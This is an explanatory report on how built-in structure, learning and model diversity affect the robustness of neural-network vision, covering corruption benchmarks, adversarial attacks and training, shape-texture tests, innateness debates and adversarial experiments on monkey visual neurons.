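# Built-in structure, learning and diversity as sources of robustness in artificial perception

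## What is robust perception, and what counts as built in or learned?

Artificial perception turns raw sensor readings, such as the pixels of a photograph or the pressure wave of a spoken word, into a judgement about what is there. Most systems that do this today are neural networks, programs that learn from examples. Robustness is how well such a system stays accurate when its inputs differ from the examples it trained on. People and other animals seem to be quite robust, while networks are often much less so, and how robust a network is depends on the kind of difference.

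A person can still recognise a panda in a photograph obscured by camera noise or fog until the animal has nearly vanished. Neural networks tend to fail sooner, and in odd ways. Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, showed people and three networks the same degraded pictures. People did better on nearly every type of damage, and under strong noise one of the networks answered "bottle" almost regardless of the picture. *Comparing deep neural networks against humans* (2017) offers the guess that people see noise as a layer in front of the object, while a network may treat it as part of the object's texture.

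A network can also mislabel a photograph after a change too small for anyone to see. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) shifted the pixel values of a panda photograph by about one step on the 255-step scale that image files use for brightness. The network's label changed from "panda" to "gibbon".

Noise and fog are common corruptions, meaning degradations that nobody directs. They are one kind of distribution shift, which is any difference between the inputs of training and those of use. The cartoon panda is another example. The gibbon label came from an adversarial perturbation, a small change, within a stated size limit, that someone chose because it causes an error. Because an attacker searches for a network's weak spot, we can learn rather little about attacks from evidence about fog.

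### How a network turns pixels into a label

A neural network consists of simple units in layers. Each unit multiplies its incoming numbers by adjustable weights, adds up the products and passes the sum through a rule called the nonlinearity or activation function. A common one, ReLU, outputs zero for any negative sum and leaves positive sums unchanged. Without a nonlinearity, a stack of layers of any depth would compute only a weighted sum of its inputs. Training compares the output with the correct label, computes a loss (a number for how wrong the output was) and adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. The gradient, a list of slopes of the loss with one entry per weight, gives that direction.

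In the simplest design, a fully connected network, every unit connects to every unit in the layer below. A convolution instead slides one small filter, say three pixels by three, across the whole picture, using the same weights everywhere. A filter that detects an edge in the top left corner therefore also works in the bottom right. A fully connected network has to learn each feature separately at each position, which *The Good, The Efficient and the Inductive Biases* (2024) explains takes far more data. Kunihiko Fukushima built the first convolutional network in 1980, after discoveries about the brain's visual cortex, as Quanta Magazine's *AI Researchers Fight Noise by Turning to Biology* recounts.

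Transformers, which came from language processing, cut the input into pieces and compute, layer by layer, how strongly each piece should draw on every other, instead of sliding a filter across the input. Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues (2020), in *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words*, cut pictures into small square patches, treated them like words, and got excellent results after training on large amounts of data. Such a vision transformer assumes less about images than a network with sliding filters does. According to *An Image is Worth More Than 16x16 Patches* (2024), it drops the built-in progression from small regions to large ones and weakens the assumption that neighbouring pixels are related.

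### How researchers measure robustness

Most experiments on vision start from ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs in 1,000 categories. The usual test for common corruptions is ImageNet-C. Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) made it in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* by using software to damage ImageNet's test photographs in 15 ways: three kinds of noise, four kinds of blur, snow, frost, fog, brightness, contrast, elastic stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each comes at five severities, which makes 75 damaged versions of the test set.

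Hendrycks and Dietterich score a network on each of 15 corruptions by adding up its error rates over five severities and dividing by the same sum for AlexNet, an older network. The average of the 15 ratios, in percent, is the mean corruption error (mCE), so AlexNet scores 100. ResNet-50, a convolutional network common in this literature, scored 76.7. Part of that gain reflects its better accuracy on clean pictures, where its error rate was 23.9% against AlexNet's 43.5%. When Hendrycks and Dietterich measured only how far performance fell from its clean level, they found hardly any progress from AlexNet to ResNet-50.

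The benchmark's rules rightly discourage training on the 15 corruptions, since a network can pass a noise test by having learned that particular noise. In the noise experiments, Geirhos and colleagues trained a network on salt-and-pepper noise (random black and white dots), and it then performed at chance on uniform noise, which looks much the same to a person.

Some datasets test wider shifts by using renditions of objects. ImageNet-R, introduced by Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, contains 30,000 renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes, including paintings, cartoons, toys and embroideries. ResNet-50 mislabelled 7.9% of ordinary photographs from those classes and 63.9% of the renditions. ImageNet-Sketch uses sketches without detailed texture or colour. Hendrycks and colleagues also tested photographs of shopfronts, where the methods that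 helped with renditions did little. Errors roughly doubled when the shops were in France instead of North America, whatever the training method. Calling a model "robust" is therefore not very informative without naming the kind of difference it was tested on.

An adversarial test needs a limit, or budget, on how much an attack can change a picture. The most common limit, written ℓ∞, caps the change to any single pixel value. According to *VanillaBench* (2026), the public leaderboard RobustBench sets this cap at 4/255 on ImageNet and 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures. AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, then searches within that limit for changes that cause a wrong label, and the score is the share of pictures still labelled correctly. *Beyond Accuracy* (2025) reports scores below 10% for nearly all ordinary networks. One of the specially hardened classifiers in *Adversarial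 robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) scored 53.1%, compared with 79.1% on unaltered pictures.

Hendrycks and Dietterich put the contrast between corruption and attack in symbols. Let *f* be the classifier, *x* a picture and *y* its correct label. Corruption robustness is an average over corruptions *c*, weighted by how often each occurs in the world:

$$\mathbb{E}_{c\sim C}\big[P(f(c(x))=y)\big]$$

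Adversarial robustness is a minimum over all changes δ smaller than a budget *b*:

$$\min_{\|\delta\|<b} P(f(x+\delta)=y)$$

In practice the attacker picks a separate δ for each picture, which makes the minimum even lower. A classifier with a high average can still have a minimum of zero.

Vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures in words, have the same problems as older networks. *VLM-RobustBench* (2026) found that their robustness to everyday corruptions does not depend simply on their size, and in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026), the performance of undefended models fell to near zero under attack. Corruption can also harm a model without lowering its accuracy. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 models and found that mild corruption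 sometimes raised accuracy while disrupting how a model spread its probability over the possible answers.

### Attacks, and training against them

The recipe for the panda fits on one line:

$$\eta = \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta,x,y)\big)$$

Here η is the perturbation, *J* is the loss and θ is the network's weights. The gradient ∇ₓ*J* is calculated as in training, but with respect to the pixels instead of the weights. It shows whether raising each pixel value would raise or lower the loss. The sign keeps only that direction, so the attacker moves every pixel value by the same tiny ε, up or down, whichever raises the loss.

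Such a small perturbation can matter because all its changes push a unit's sum in the same direction. For a unit with *n* inputs and weights of average size *m*, the chosen perturbation shifts the sum by ε*mn*. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so if ε = 0.007 and, for illustration, every weight has size 0.01, the shift is about 10.5. Random noise of the same size pushes the sum up as often as down, so its typical shift is about 0.03. Goodfellow and colleagues found a practical consequence of this with handwritten digits. A network without any protection got 89.4% of attacked digits wrong, and training on random noise reduced that only to 86.2%.

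Adversarial training replaces the random noise with attacks on the network as it learns. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it as one problem inside another:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big]$$

*S* is the set of allowed perturbations and *L* is the loss. The inner part of the formula is the attack, which holds the weights fixed and finds the allowed change to each picture that makes the loss largest. The outer part is training, which adjusts the weights to lower the loss on those worst versions. The new weights have new weak spots, so the attack starts again on the next batch. For the inner search, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps like the one in the panda example and, after each step, moves any pixel that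 exceeds the budget back within it.

If the inner maximum is small, no change within *S* will fool the network on those pictures. The formula doesn't cover larger changes or other kinds, such as fog, and in the rendition experiments of Hendrycks and colleagues, an adversarially trained network did slightly worse than the plain one. The guarantee also holds only if the search finds the maximum. Mądry and colleagues restarted their search from 100,000 random points around single pictures and kept arriving at nearly the same loss, which is encouraging but doesn't prove that they had found the maximum.

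Because these attacks depend on gradients, a defence can score well in tests without making the network any less fragile. Some defences do this by making the gradient useless to the attack, which is called gradient masking. An adjusted attack then succeeds. This is why researchers call for adaptive attacks, which the tester designs with knowledge of the defence. Hiding the weights also gives little protection, because a perturbation made for one network often fools another with a different design and different training data, a tendency called transferability.

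### Shape, texture and the cue-conflict test

Many experiments on robustness also report a network's shape bias. The measure comes from Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, where CNN stands for convolutional neural network. They put the texture of one object on the shape of another, elephant skin on a cat for instance, and collected labels from people and networks. Each of their 1,280 cue-conflict images has two defensible answers. If *n*ₛ answers follow the shape and *n*ₜ the texture, then

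$$\text{shape bias} = \frac{n_s}{n_s+n_t}$$

People had a shape bias of 95.9%, compared with 22.1% for ResNet-50. The researchers then trained the same architecture on ImageNet pictures repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the category. The retrained network's shape bias was 81%.

The number ignores every answer that matches neither cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that gets 8% of shapes and 2% of textures right therefore scores the same as one with 80% and 20%. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) objects that the "texture" in these images still contains colour and bits of contour, and that people answered by clicking on icons, which may have nudged them towards shape. The test is probably best read, as in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance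 with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (2026), as measuring which cue a network follows when the two disagree. It doesn't measure how far a network relies on either cue in ordinary photographs, where the two mostly agree.

### Where a prior can enter

The robustness in the repainting experiment is hard to classify as either "built in" or "learned". The architecture stayed the same, so the new preference was learned. But the researchers had decided beforehand that texture should not count, and they built that decision into the data.

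A prior, or inductive bias, is whatever makes a learner favour some solutions over others before it sees data. Definitions differ on whether the training data itself can be a source of this bias. Bencomo, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Teasing Apart Architecture and Initial Weights as Sources of Inductive Bias*, count only factors other than the data. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, include the training data alongside architecture, loss and optimisation method. The wider definition suits this report better, because a designer's knowledge can enter a system almost anywhere.

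Built-in structure can come from the sensor. The human eye has a fovea, a small pit where light receptors are densely packed, so the brain receives an image that is sharp in one region and blurry around it, while an artificial network normally receives an image that is equally sharp everywhere. Structure can also be built into the architecture. In a toy example from the shortcut study, stars always appeared in the top right or bottom left of the training pictures, and moons in the other two corners. A fully connected network learned the positions and ignored the shapes, so its accuracy fell to chance once the objects moved. A convolutional network cannot easily learn this shortcut because it applies the same filters across the whole image.

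Designers can also fix some of the weights. *Explicitly Modeling Subcortical Vision with a Neuro-Inspired Front-End Improves CNN Robustness* (Piper, Oliveira and Marques, 2025) places a fixed first stage, modelled on the retina and early visual brain, before an ordinary trainable network. The fixed stage is called the front-end and the learned remainder the back-end. Designers also choose the training objective. The usual loss encourages a network to stop at the first simple predictor that works, and adversarial training amounts to using a different objective. Data augmentation, which means training on deliberately altered copies of the data, relies on built-in knowledge as well as learning, because somebody has to know which alterations leave the label intact, as *A Primer on Bayesian Neural Networks* (2023) observes. For example, turning a picture of a panda upside down doesn't change its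 label, but turning a 6 upside down makes it a 9. The order of training, such as showing blurred pictures before sharp ones, is also a designer's choice, although all the resulting weights are learned.

So "built in" and "learned" are the ends of a range, and Bencomo and colleagues studied a case near the middle. They used meta-learning, in which an outer training process runs through many small tasks to find starting weights that let a network learn the next task quickly. Given five labelled pictures of a new concept, a fully connected network with random starting weights reached 63.5% accuracy and a convolutional one reached 71.7%. Meta-learned starting weights raised these figures to 82.3% and 84.2%, reducing the convolutional network's advantage from 8.2 percentage points to 1.9. Every architecture did badly on tasks far from those used in the outer process. The meta-learned weights are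 built in with respect to the new task, since they are set before it begins, but they were learned by the outer process.

Evolution plays much the same role for an animal. It is a slow search over generations, and the individual inherits the result as innate structure (organisation present before any sensory experience) and plasticity (the capacity to change with experience). As Geirhos and colleagues note about their noise experiments, humans have encountered distortions both during evolution and in their own lifetimes, but people also coped with artificial distortions that neither can have included. Comparing an adult with a trained network therefore shows that robustness is possible, but not whether it came from evolution or experience. Copying biology doesn't settle this either. A fixed front-end is innate for the machine, but the recordings behind such models usually come from adult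 animals, whose neurons had years of visual experience to shape them.

### Two questions

One question is how much of a system's robustness should be built in and how much should come from data, staged training or test-time adaptation, which adjusts a trained system on the unlabelled inputs it receives in use. The right balance may differ between fog and deliberate attacks, and there is no general theory for choosing it. Matching priors to data is still largely trial and error, according to *Language Models Can Benefit from Domain-Specific Inductive Biases* (2026).

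The other question is whether diversity adds robustness. An ensemble combines the outputs of several models into one decision, and it gains little if they all fail on the same inputs. Error consistency measures how much two systems succeed and fail on the same inputs beyond what their accuracies predict. Two classifiers that are each right 90% of the time, and whose errors are independent, will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of inputs by chance, so only agreement above that level points to shared weaknesses. A single network can also be diverse if it mixes different nonlinearities. Against an attacker, the benefit of diversity depends largely on transferability, which is how often a perturbation that fools one model also fools others. Diversity gives no protection against a perturbation that fools every member of an ensemble.

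## Why expect robustness from built-in structure, and why from learning?

A colt can walk within hours of birth, and a spider can hunt without practice. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning*, takes cases like these as evidence that most animal behaviour comes from the genome. He doubts that even a much better learning algorithm could explain these abilities, because the animals have had almost no experience to learn from. He contrasts them with a network that learned to answer questions about pictures from more than ten million labelled examples. To get that many labels in a year, a child would have to ask a question every three seconds, day and night.

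Fostering experiments are better evidence of built-in structure than early competence, because they separate inheritance from upbringing. Some closely related species of deer mice dig very different burrows, and pups raised by a foster mother of the other species still dig like their biological parents. Zador also describes monkeys that had never seen a face and preferred faces on first seeing them. Which individuals a monkey recognises still depends on experience, so monkeys seem to inherit a scaffold that learning fills in. Early competence can't show whether the same scaffold lets an adult recognise a face through fog.

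### What fits into a genome

If structure is innate, the genome has to carry it, and there isn't much room. The human genome has about 3 × 10⁹ letters. Each letter is one of four, which makes two bits, so the whole genome holds about 6 × 10⁹ bits, or less than a gigabyte. Zador sets this against a brain of about 10¹¹ neurons with at least 1,000 connections each, or 10¹⁴ connections in all. To name the target of one connection, the genome would have to pick one neuron out of 10¹¹, which takes log₂ 10¹¹ ≈ 37 bits. A full list of connections would therefore need

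$$10^{14}\times 37 = 3.7\times 10^{15}\ \text{bits}$$

That is about 600,000 times what the genome can hold, even if it described only the brain. The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, so a table of every possible pair takes about 90,000 bits, well within the up to 200 million bits its genome can hold.

A mammal's genome must therefore contain rules for wiring the brain instead of a list of connections. For example, the rule "connect to your four nearest neighbours" can wire a grid of any size. Zador calls this constraint the genomic bottleneck and suspects that it benefits animals, because rules short enough to fit in the genome have to be fairly generic, and generic wiring may generalise better than wiring fitted closely to one task.

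Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024), in *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, built an artificial version. They alternated between training a network to read handwritten digits and training a much smaller "genomic" network to reproduce its weights. The small network received the labels of two units and output the strength of the connection between them. It had 322 times fewer weights than the digit reader, so it could not store each of the reader's weights separately and had to capture regularities among them. The digit reader it generated got 94% of new digits right before any further training, compared with about 98% for a fully trained one.

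The benefits of inherited wiring carried over to new tasks only in some cases. When the task changed from digits to clothing, learning with the inherited wiring was somewhat slower than from a random start. Shuvaev and colleagues then trained a deeper, convolutional network on small colour pictures of animals and vehicles and moved it to house numbers. Compressed wiring for the first two layers sped up learning more than a direct copy of those layers did, but compressed wiring for the last two layers was worse than none. Early layers therefore seem to be the safer place for inherited structure, which is mildly encouraging for attempts to copy the retina and the early visual brain. However, these experiments measured learning speed on ordinary pictures, and the results could be different for robustness to noise or attack.

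Sinz and colleagues argue in *Engineering a less artificial intelligence* that if two learners have identical training data and one is more robust to new conditions, the difference must lie in their inductive biases. Brains cope with comparatively drastic changes, so they are a sensible place to look for better biases. The argument's weak point is the assumption of identical data. Children don't learn to see from a million unrelated photographs, so part of the brain's advantage could come from what it has seen.

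### Fitting the world densely

Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020), in *Direct-fit to nature*, put far more weight on the data. They argue that brains and artificial networks both learn by "direct fit", adjusting enormous numbers of connections until they fit the world, without ever finding simple rules behind it. Such a learner interpolates, handling a new case by its closeness to cases it has already met. It is poor at extrapolating, or going beyond the range of its experience. A network that learns a wavy curve from points between −5 and 5 can trace the curve almost perfectly in that range and still be badly wrong at 10.

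Hasson and colleagues' main example from vision is FaceNet, a network with 140 million weights. It trained on 200 million pictures of 8 million people and then scored 95–99% on common face-recognition tests, including on people it had never seen. They attribute this performance to the density and variety of the training pictures. They expect the same network would do worse on East Asian faces if it trained only on Western ones.

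On the direct-fit account, a system becomes robust to a distribution shift by sampling so widely that its training data already cover the new conditions. For example, fog is not a shift for a network trained on many foggy images. The account also fits the noise experiments of Geirhos and colleagues, in which training a network on one kind of noise did not protect it against another. *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* adds some support with simulations of newborn chicks, which suggest that direct fit is a viable way of learning to see.

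Adversarial perturbations are harder to explain. The altered panda is closer to the original photograph than almost any other picture of a panda, so a learner that relies on closeness should classify it correctly. Dense sampling evidently leaves gaps in some directions, and an attacker can search for them.

Sutton (2019), in *The Bitter Lesson*, also favours learning, basing his case on the history of AI. He argues that researchers who built in their own knowledge made quick progress and then got stuck, while search and learning kept improving as computation became cheaper. The chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. In speech recognition, statistical methods overtook systems that contained knowledge of words, phonemes and the vocal tract. Computer vision researchers replaced hand-designed features with neural networks. Sutton concludes that designers should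 build in only methods for discovering structure, and leave out their own discoveries about space, objects or symmetries. A week later, Brooks noted in *A Better Lesson* that this agreed with what many newcomers to AI already thought.

The vision example is less clear-cut than the others because, by Sutton's own account, the winning networks kept convolution and certain invariances. His lesson is also about performance as computation grows, and more computation doesn't always produce more data. A Go program can generate data by playing itself, but a vision system that needs pictures of snow usually needs someone to take them, or to simulate them using some knowledge of how snow changes an image.

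### Marcus against LeCun

Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, gives his side of a debate that he had in October 2017 with Yann LeCun, who is best known for his work on convolutional networks. The hosts, the NYU Center for Mind, Brain and Consciousness, in *Does Artificial Intelligence Need More Innate Machinery?*, framed it as a choice between general mechanisms for learning and much more innate machinery for particular domains. Marcus writes the question as a formula:

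$$\text{cognition} = f(a, r, k, e)$$

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate formats for representing things, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. For a blank slate, *r* and *k* are zero and *a* is minimal. Marcus listed ten things he thought AI should have from the start, including representations of objects, causality and translational invariance (recognising a thing wherever it appears). When the moderator pressed him, LeCun answered that none of the ten needed to be innate. This was surprising from LeCun, since convolution builds in something very close to translational invariance. As Marcus points out, LeCun wrote in 1989 that generalisation improves with the amount of built-in knowledge.

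Most of Marcus's case concerns DeepMind's Go program, AlphaGo Zero. Its programmers supplied the rules, the board, convolutional layers, a method for searching possible moves, and a way to exploit the board's rotations and reflections, even though DeepMind described the program as having mastered Go from a blank slate. DeepMind's earlier program for Atari video games had no built-in rules or search. Marcus infers that the extra structure gave AlphaGo Zero some of its strength, although he knew of no published test of the Atari program on Go. He also concedes that nobody had searched systematically for innate knowledge that helps across many kinds of problems.

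A few months later LeCun discussed the same subject with the linguist and computer scientist Christopher Manning. See (2018), who moderated, reports in *Deep learning structure and innate priors* that both considered structure necessary. Manning called it a necessary good because it lets a system learn more from less data, while LeCun called it a necessary evil because every structural assumption is wrong for some of the data. He claimed that a network without the constraints would work just as well after longer training, and that convolutional networks might be obsolete within ten years. The later success of vision transformers trained on large amounts of data partly supported his view.

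The camps overlap more than the debates suggest. LeCun co-authored *Toward Next-Generation Artificial Intelligence* (Zador, Richards and colleagues, 2022), which called for investment in AI research that draws on neuroscience. The camps still disagree about how specific the built-in structure should be, and whether it is worth keeping once data and learning methods improve.

### Why every learner needs a prior

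A small example shows that some prior is unavoidable. If a picture has three pixels, each black or white, only eight pictures are possible. Suppose a learner sees the correct label, A or B, for six of them and has to predict the other two. Those two can be labelled in four ways, all of which fit the training data. Whatever the learner predicts, it gets both labels right in one case, one right in two cases, and none right in the last, so its average accuracy across the four is 50%, the same as guessing. To do better, it needs a prior that makes some combinations of labels more likely than others.

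No-free-lunch theorems extend this to learning in general. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) describes a version that concerns individual tasks rather than an average over tasks. For every learner, there is a task on which it will probably do badly, although some other learner achieves perfect accuracy.

Marcus and Zador both cite the no free lunch theorem, which rules out a blank slate but gives no reason to prefer a brain's prior to any other. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) discusses a far more general prior, which favours labellings that a short computer program can produce. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* argues that the problems people care about share a lot of structure and that the biases of ordinary neural networks already suit them. LeCun can therefore accept the theorem and still want priors to be minimal.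 The theorem also does not explain fragility, because it concerns whole tasks on which a learner does badly, whereas fog and attacks produce difficult inputs within a task that the learner otherwise does well.

### What weight sharing saves

Convolution is a much more specific prior, and it reduces the number of weights a network has to learn. The first layer of ResNet-50, for example, has 64 filters, each covering 7 by 7 pixels in three colours, which makes 7 × 7 × 3 × 64 = 9,408 weights. It applies the same weights at 112 × 112 = 12,544 positions. If each position had its own weights, the layer would need 9,408 × 12,544, or about 118 million. If every unit also took input from the whole picture of 224 by 224 pixels instead of a small window, it would need about 121 billion. Sharing weights also lets the network learn more from each picture, because all 12,544 positions contribute to training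 every weight.

Fewer weights don't translate directly into fewer training pictures, but theorists have calculated how much data built-in symmetry saves for a simpler learner, kernel regression, which predicts the value for a new input from its similarity to the training inputs. *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression* (Tahmasebi and Jegelka, 2023) proves that if the right answer stays the same under a finite set of transformations, building in that invariance effectively multiplies the number of examples by the size of the set. Quarter turns make a set of four (including no turn), so 1,000 pictures have the effect of 4,000. For a continuous symmetry, such as rotation by any angle, the learner also has fewer dimensions to cover.

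These figures are ideal, because in *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) the saving approaches the full factor only as the number of examples grows. For a signal with *d* positions that can shift along and wrap around at the end, that factor is *d*. Under the paper's assumptions, this gradual approach to the full saving may be the best any method can guarantee.

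### Wrong priors and misleading cues

The theorems assume that the symmetry is real. Suppose a designer forces a digit classifier to give the same answer for every picture and its upside-down copy. If an upside-down 6 looks exactly like a 9, the classifier can never tell the two apart. With all ten digits equally common, it will get at most 90% right, however many pictures it trains on. AlphaZero's designers avoided this kind of mistake by leaving out the board symmetries when they moved from Go to chess, where, as Marcus notes, a rotated position is not equivalent to the original.

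A prior in the starting weights is easier to correct than a fixed constraint. The network that inherited wiring for digits learned slowly on clothing, but further training could still change every weight. LeCun's objection that structural assumptions are always wrong for some of the data therefore applies most strongly to constraints that training cannot undo.

Data can mislead a learner just as permanently. The network that sorted stars from moons by position would not have learned to use shape from a million more pictures of the same kind. It needed either pictures in which position did not predict the label, or a prior against using position. Hasson and colleagues' dense sampling would supply such pictures, provided the samples varied widely in position. Convolution supplies the prior, but sharing weights across positions does not specifically make a network insensitive to brushwork or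 fog. ResNet-50 is convolutional and still mislabelled most of the renditions in ImageNet-R.

### Why resisting attacks can take more data

A learner can have enough data to classify very well but far too little to resist an attacker. In a toy example, each picture has 10,000 values and is based on a fixed pattern of +1s and −1s that the learner doesn't know. A picture in class A is the pattern plus random noise, and a picture in class B is the pattern with its signs flipped, plus noise. The noise is strong, with a standard deviation of 5 at each value. The learner averages its training pictures into a template, after flipping the signs of those from class B. To classify a new picture, it multiplies the picture by the template, value by value, and adds up the products. If the sum is positive, it answers A.

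A template made from a single training picture is mostly noise, yet it classifies more than 99.9% of new pictures correctly. For a new picture from class A, the pattern adds about 10,000 to the sum, while the noise largely cancels and typically shifts the sum by about 2,500.

An attacker who can change every value by up to 0.5 pushes each value against the template, so nothing cancels and the sum falls by about 20,000. Nearly every picture gets the wrong label. After ten training pictures, the template contains less noise for the attacker to exploit. The same attack then lowers the sum by only about 7,500, and accuracy under attack rises above 99%.

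The gap between the number of training pictures needed for ordinary accuracy and the number needed to resist an attack can grow without limit. If the pictures have 10,000 times as many values and the noise is ten times as strong, one training picture is still enough for ordinary accuracy, but resisting the same attack takes about a hundred times as many pictures as before.

A correct prior can close the gap in this toy world. If the learner is built to assume that the pattern consists of blocks of ten equal values, it can average the template within each block, and one training picture then makes it about as robust as ten did without the prior. So a prior that reduces the need for data can also make a learner more robust, if the learner was fragile because it had too little data. A photograph classifier that relies on texture is fragile for a different reason, so needing less data would not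 necessarily make it more robust.

### Is human vision worth copying?

Two participants in an online forum disagreed about how much biology can help make artificial perception robust. One predicted that sparse networks, in which most weights and activations are zero, would resist attacks as well as biological vision does, because compression filters out noise. The other replied that filtering out noise helps in the average case, while an attacker looks for the worst case, and that robustness probably requires more complex models rather than sparser ones. If so, a genomic bottleneck is also less likely to make perception robust by keeping it simple. The second participant added that many of the papers supporting sparsity had not used adaptive attacks.

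The sceptic also doubted that human vision is a good example of robust sensing. People overlook the second "the" in "the the", miss large objects that cross a video while they attend to something else, and fall for many kinds of illusion. These failures suggest that evolved vision has weaknesses of its own, which a faithful copy might inherit. They are not quite comparable to the panda mistaken for a gibbon, since most of them don't depend on a tiny change to the picture, and overlooking a word is different from confidently misreading it.

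## How robust are animal senses, and how much of that is innate?

Attackers can use a network's weights to calculate the most harmful change to a picture, but nobody can do this with a brain's connections. The belief that brains resist such attacks therefore long rested on weak tests. Experimenters could try random changes, but these are very unlikely to be nearly as harmful as the worst one. In *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*, Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) used a better test: they trained a network to imitate part of a monkey's brain, attacked the network, and showed the monkey the resulting pictures.

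### Attacking neurons in a monkey's brain

Electrodes recorded from 21 sites in inferotemporal cortex (IT), each a small cluster of neurons. IT is the last stage of the pathway that primates use to recognise objects. It corresponds loosely to the layer of a network just before the one that outputs a label.

The researchers modeled the monkey's neurons with an adversarially trained ResNet-50 that had 21 added outputs, one for each recording site. Each day for six days, they attacked the model with projected gradient descent, searching for the change to each picture that would most raise or lower one site's predicted response. They then showed the monkey the original and altered pictures for a tenth of a second each, counted the electrical pulses at every site, and retrained the model on the results. The attacks became more effective as the model improved. Under the tightest limit on how much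 a picture could change, their effect on the monkey's neurons grew 2.7-fold between the second day and the sixth.

If *r*ᵢ(*x*) is the response of site *i* to picture *x*, the site's sensitivity is the largest change in response that the budget ε allows, averaged over pictures:

$$s_i(\varepsilon)=\mathbb{E}_x\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|<\varepsilon}\,|r_i(x)-r_i(x+\delta)|\Big]$$

Guo and colleagues divided this by the standard deviation of the site's responses to ordinary pictures, so that a neuron's pulses could be compared with a network unit's output. Their budget limits the ℓ2 size of the change to a picture, which is the square root of the sum of all squared pixel changes. With pixel values between 0 and 1, turning a single black pixel white is a change of size 1.73. A change of size 1, spread evenly over the picture, alters each value by less than one step on the 255-step scale. When 50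 people tried to detect changes of that size, they were right 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Units of an ordinary ResNet-50 were about ten times as sensitive as the monkey's sites, which fits the usual view that brains are more robust. But units of two adversarially trained networks were slightly less sensitive than the sites. The monkey's figure is also a lower bound on sensitivity, because the attacks on its sites relied on an imperfect model of them, while the attacks on the networks used their real weights and kept the best of 100 attempts.

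Small changes could reverse a site's preferences. One site normally responded strongly to pressure gauges and weakly to dogs. With a budget of 2.5, the researchers altered pictures of dogs so that the site responded to them as strongly as to its most preferred category. With a budget of 10, altered pictures from the least preferred categories drove 17 sites to an average of 310 pulses per second, compared with 216 for unaltered pictures from the most preferred categories. The altered pictures usually looked nothing like the most preferred category. The attack worked on all 21 sites tested, though that is a small sample.

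### Why fragile neurons need not mean fragile perception

Guo and colleagues call this an apparent paradox because perception seems robust but the neurons it depends on are not. They suggest that either primates recognise objects less robustly than people assume, or the brain corrects the neurons' errors somewhere, perhaps by combining signals from many of them.

*A comment on Guo et al. (2022)* (Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog, 2022) replies that the paradox depends on the false premise that IT codes categories sparsely, with only a few neurons for each. If the monkey still saw a dog, as they assume, information about the category must be spread over many neurons. They add that robust neurons are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust system.

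Suppose a brain decides between "dog" and "gauge" by averaging 100 sites, each of which favours "dog" by one unit. An attack that shifts one site by five units lowers the average only from 1 to 0.95, so the answer is still "dog". An attack that shifts every site by just 1.1 units reverses the answer, even though each site changes far less than the single site did in the first attack. The result for the adversarially trained networks therefore does not prove that they recognise objects more reliably than a monkey does.

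The comment's logic is right, but its assumption that the monkey was not fooled is untested. The monkey only had to keep its eyes on a dot and did not report what it saw. Later work also makes it harder to assume that the large number of neurons involved protects perception. In *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025) steered groups of IT sites, typically ten at a time, in three macaques. They could raise the activity of chosen sites while leaving the other recorded sites mostly unchanged. Activity shifted in the intended direction by an average of 2.7 standard deviations, compared with a normal range of about four for a site. They also reproduced the letters of the MIT logo as a pattern of neural activity.

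The altered pictures looked almost identical to the originals. Gaziv and colleagues suggest that many states of IT may correspond to the same percept, which would explain how perception can stay stable when neural activity is altered. But the experiment steered only ten sites, and IT has roughly 10 million neurons, so it is unclear whether anyone could steer enough of them to change what the animal sees. The experiment also didn't test behaviour.

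Similar sensitivity also doesn't imply similar vision. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compares the evidence for different categories in networks with the evidence in monkey IT and V4, an earlier visual area. Nine adversarially trained networks agreed well with one another but poorly with the monkeys.

### Small changes that sway people

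*Are Deep Neural Networks Adequate Behavioural Models of Human Visual Perception?* (2023) describes what a full human equivalent of a targeted attack would be. The attacker would have to be able to take any picture, such as one of bananas, and make a person see any category the attacker chooses, such as a crocodile, by changing the picture only slightly. The change has to be small because an attacker who could alter the picture freely could replace the bananas with a crocodile.

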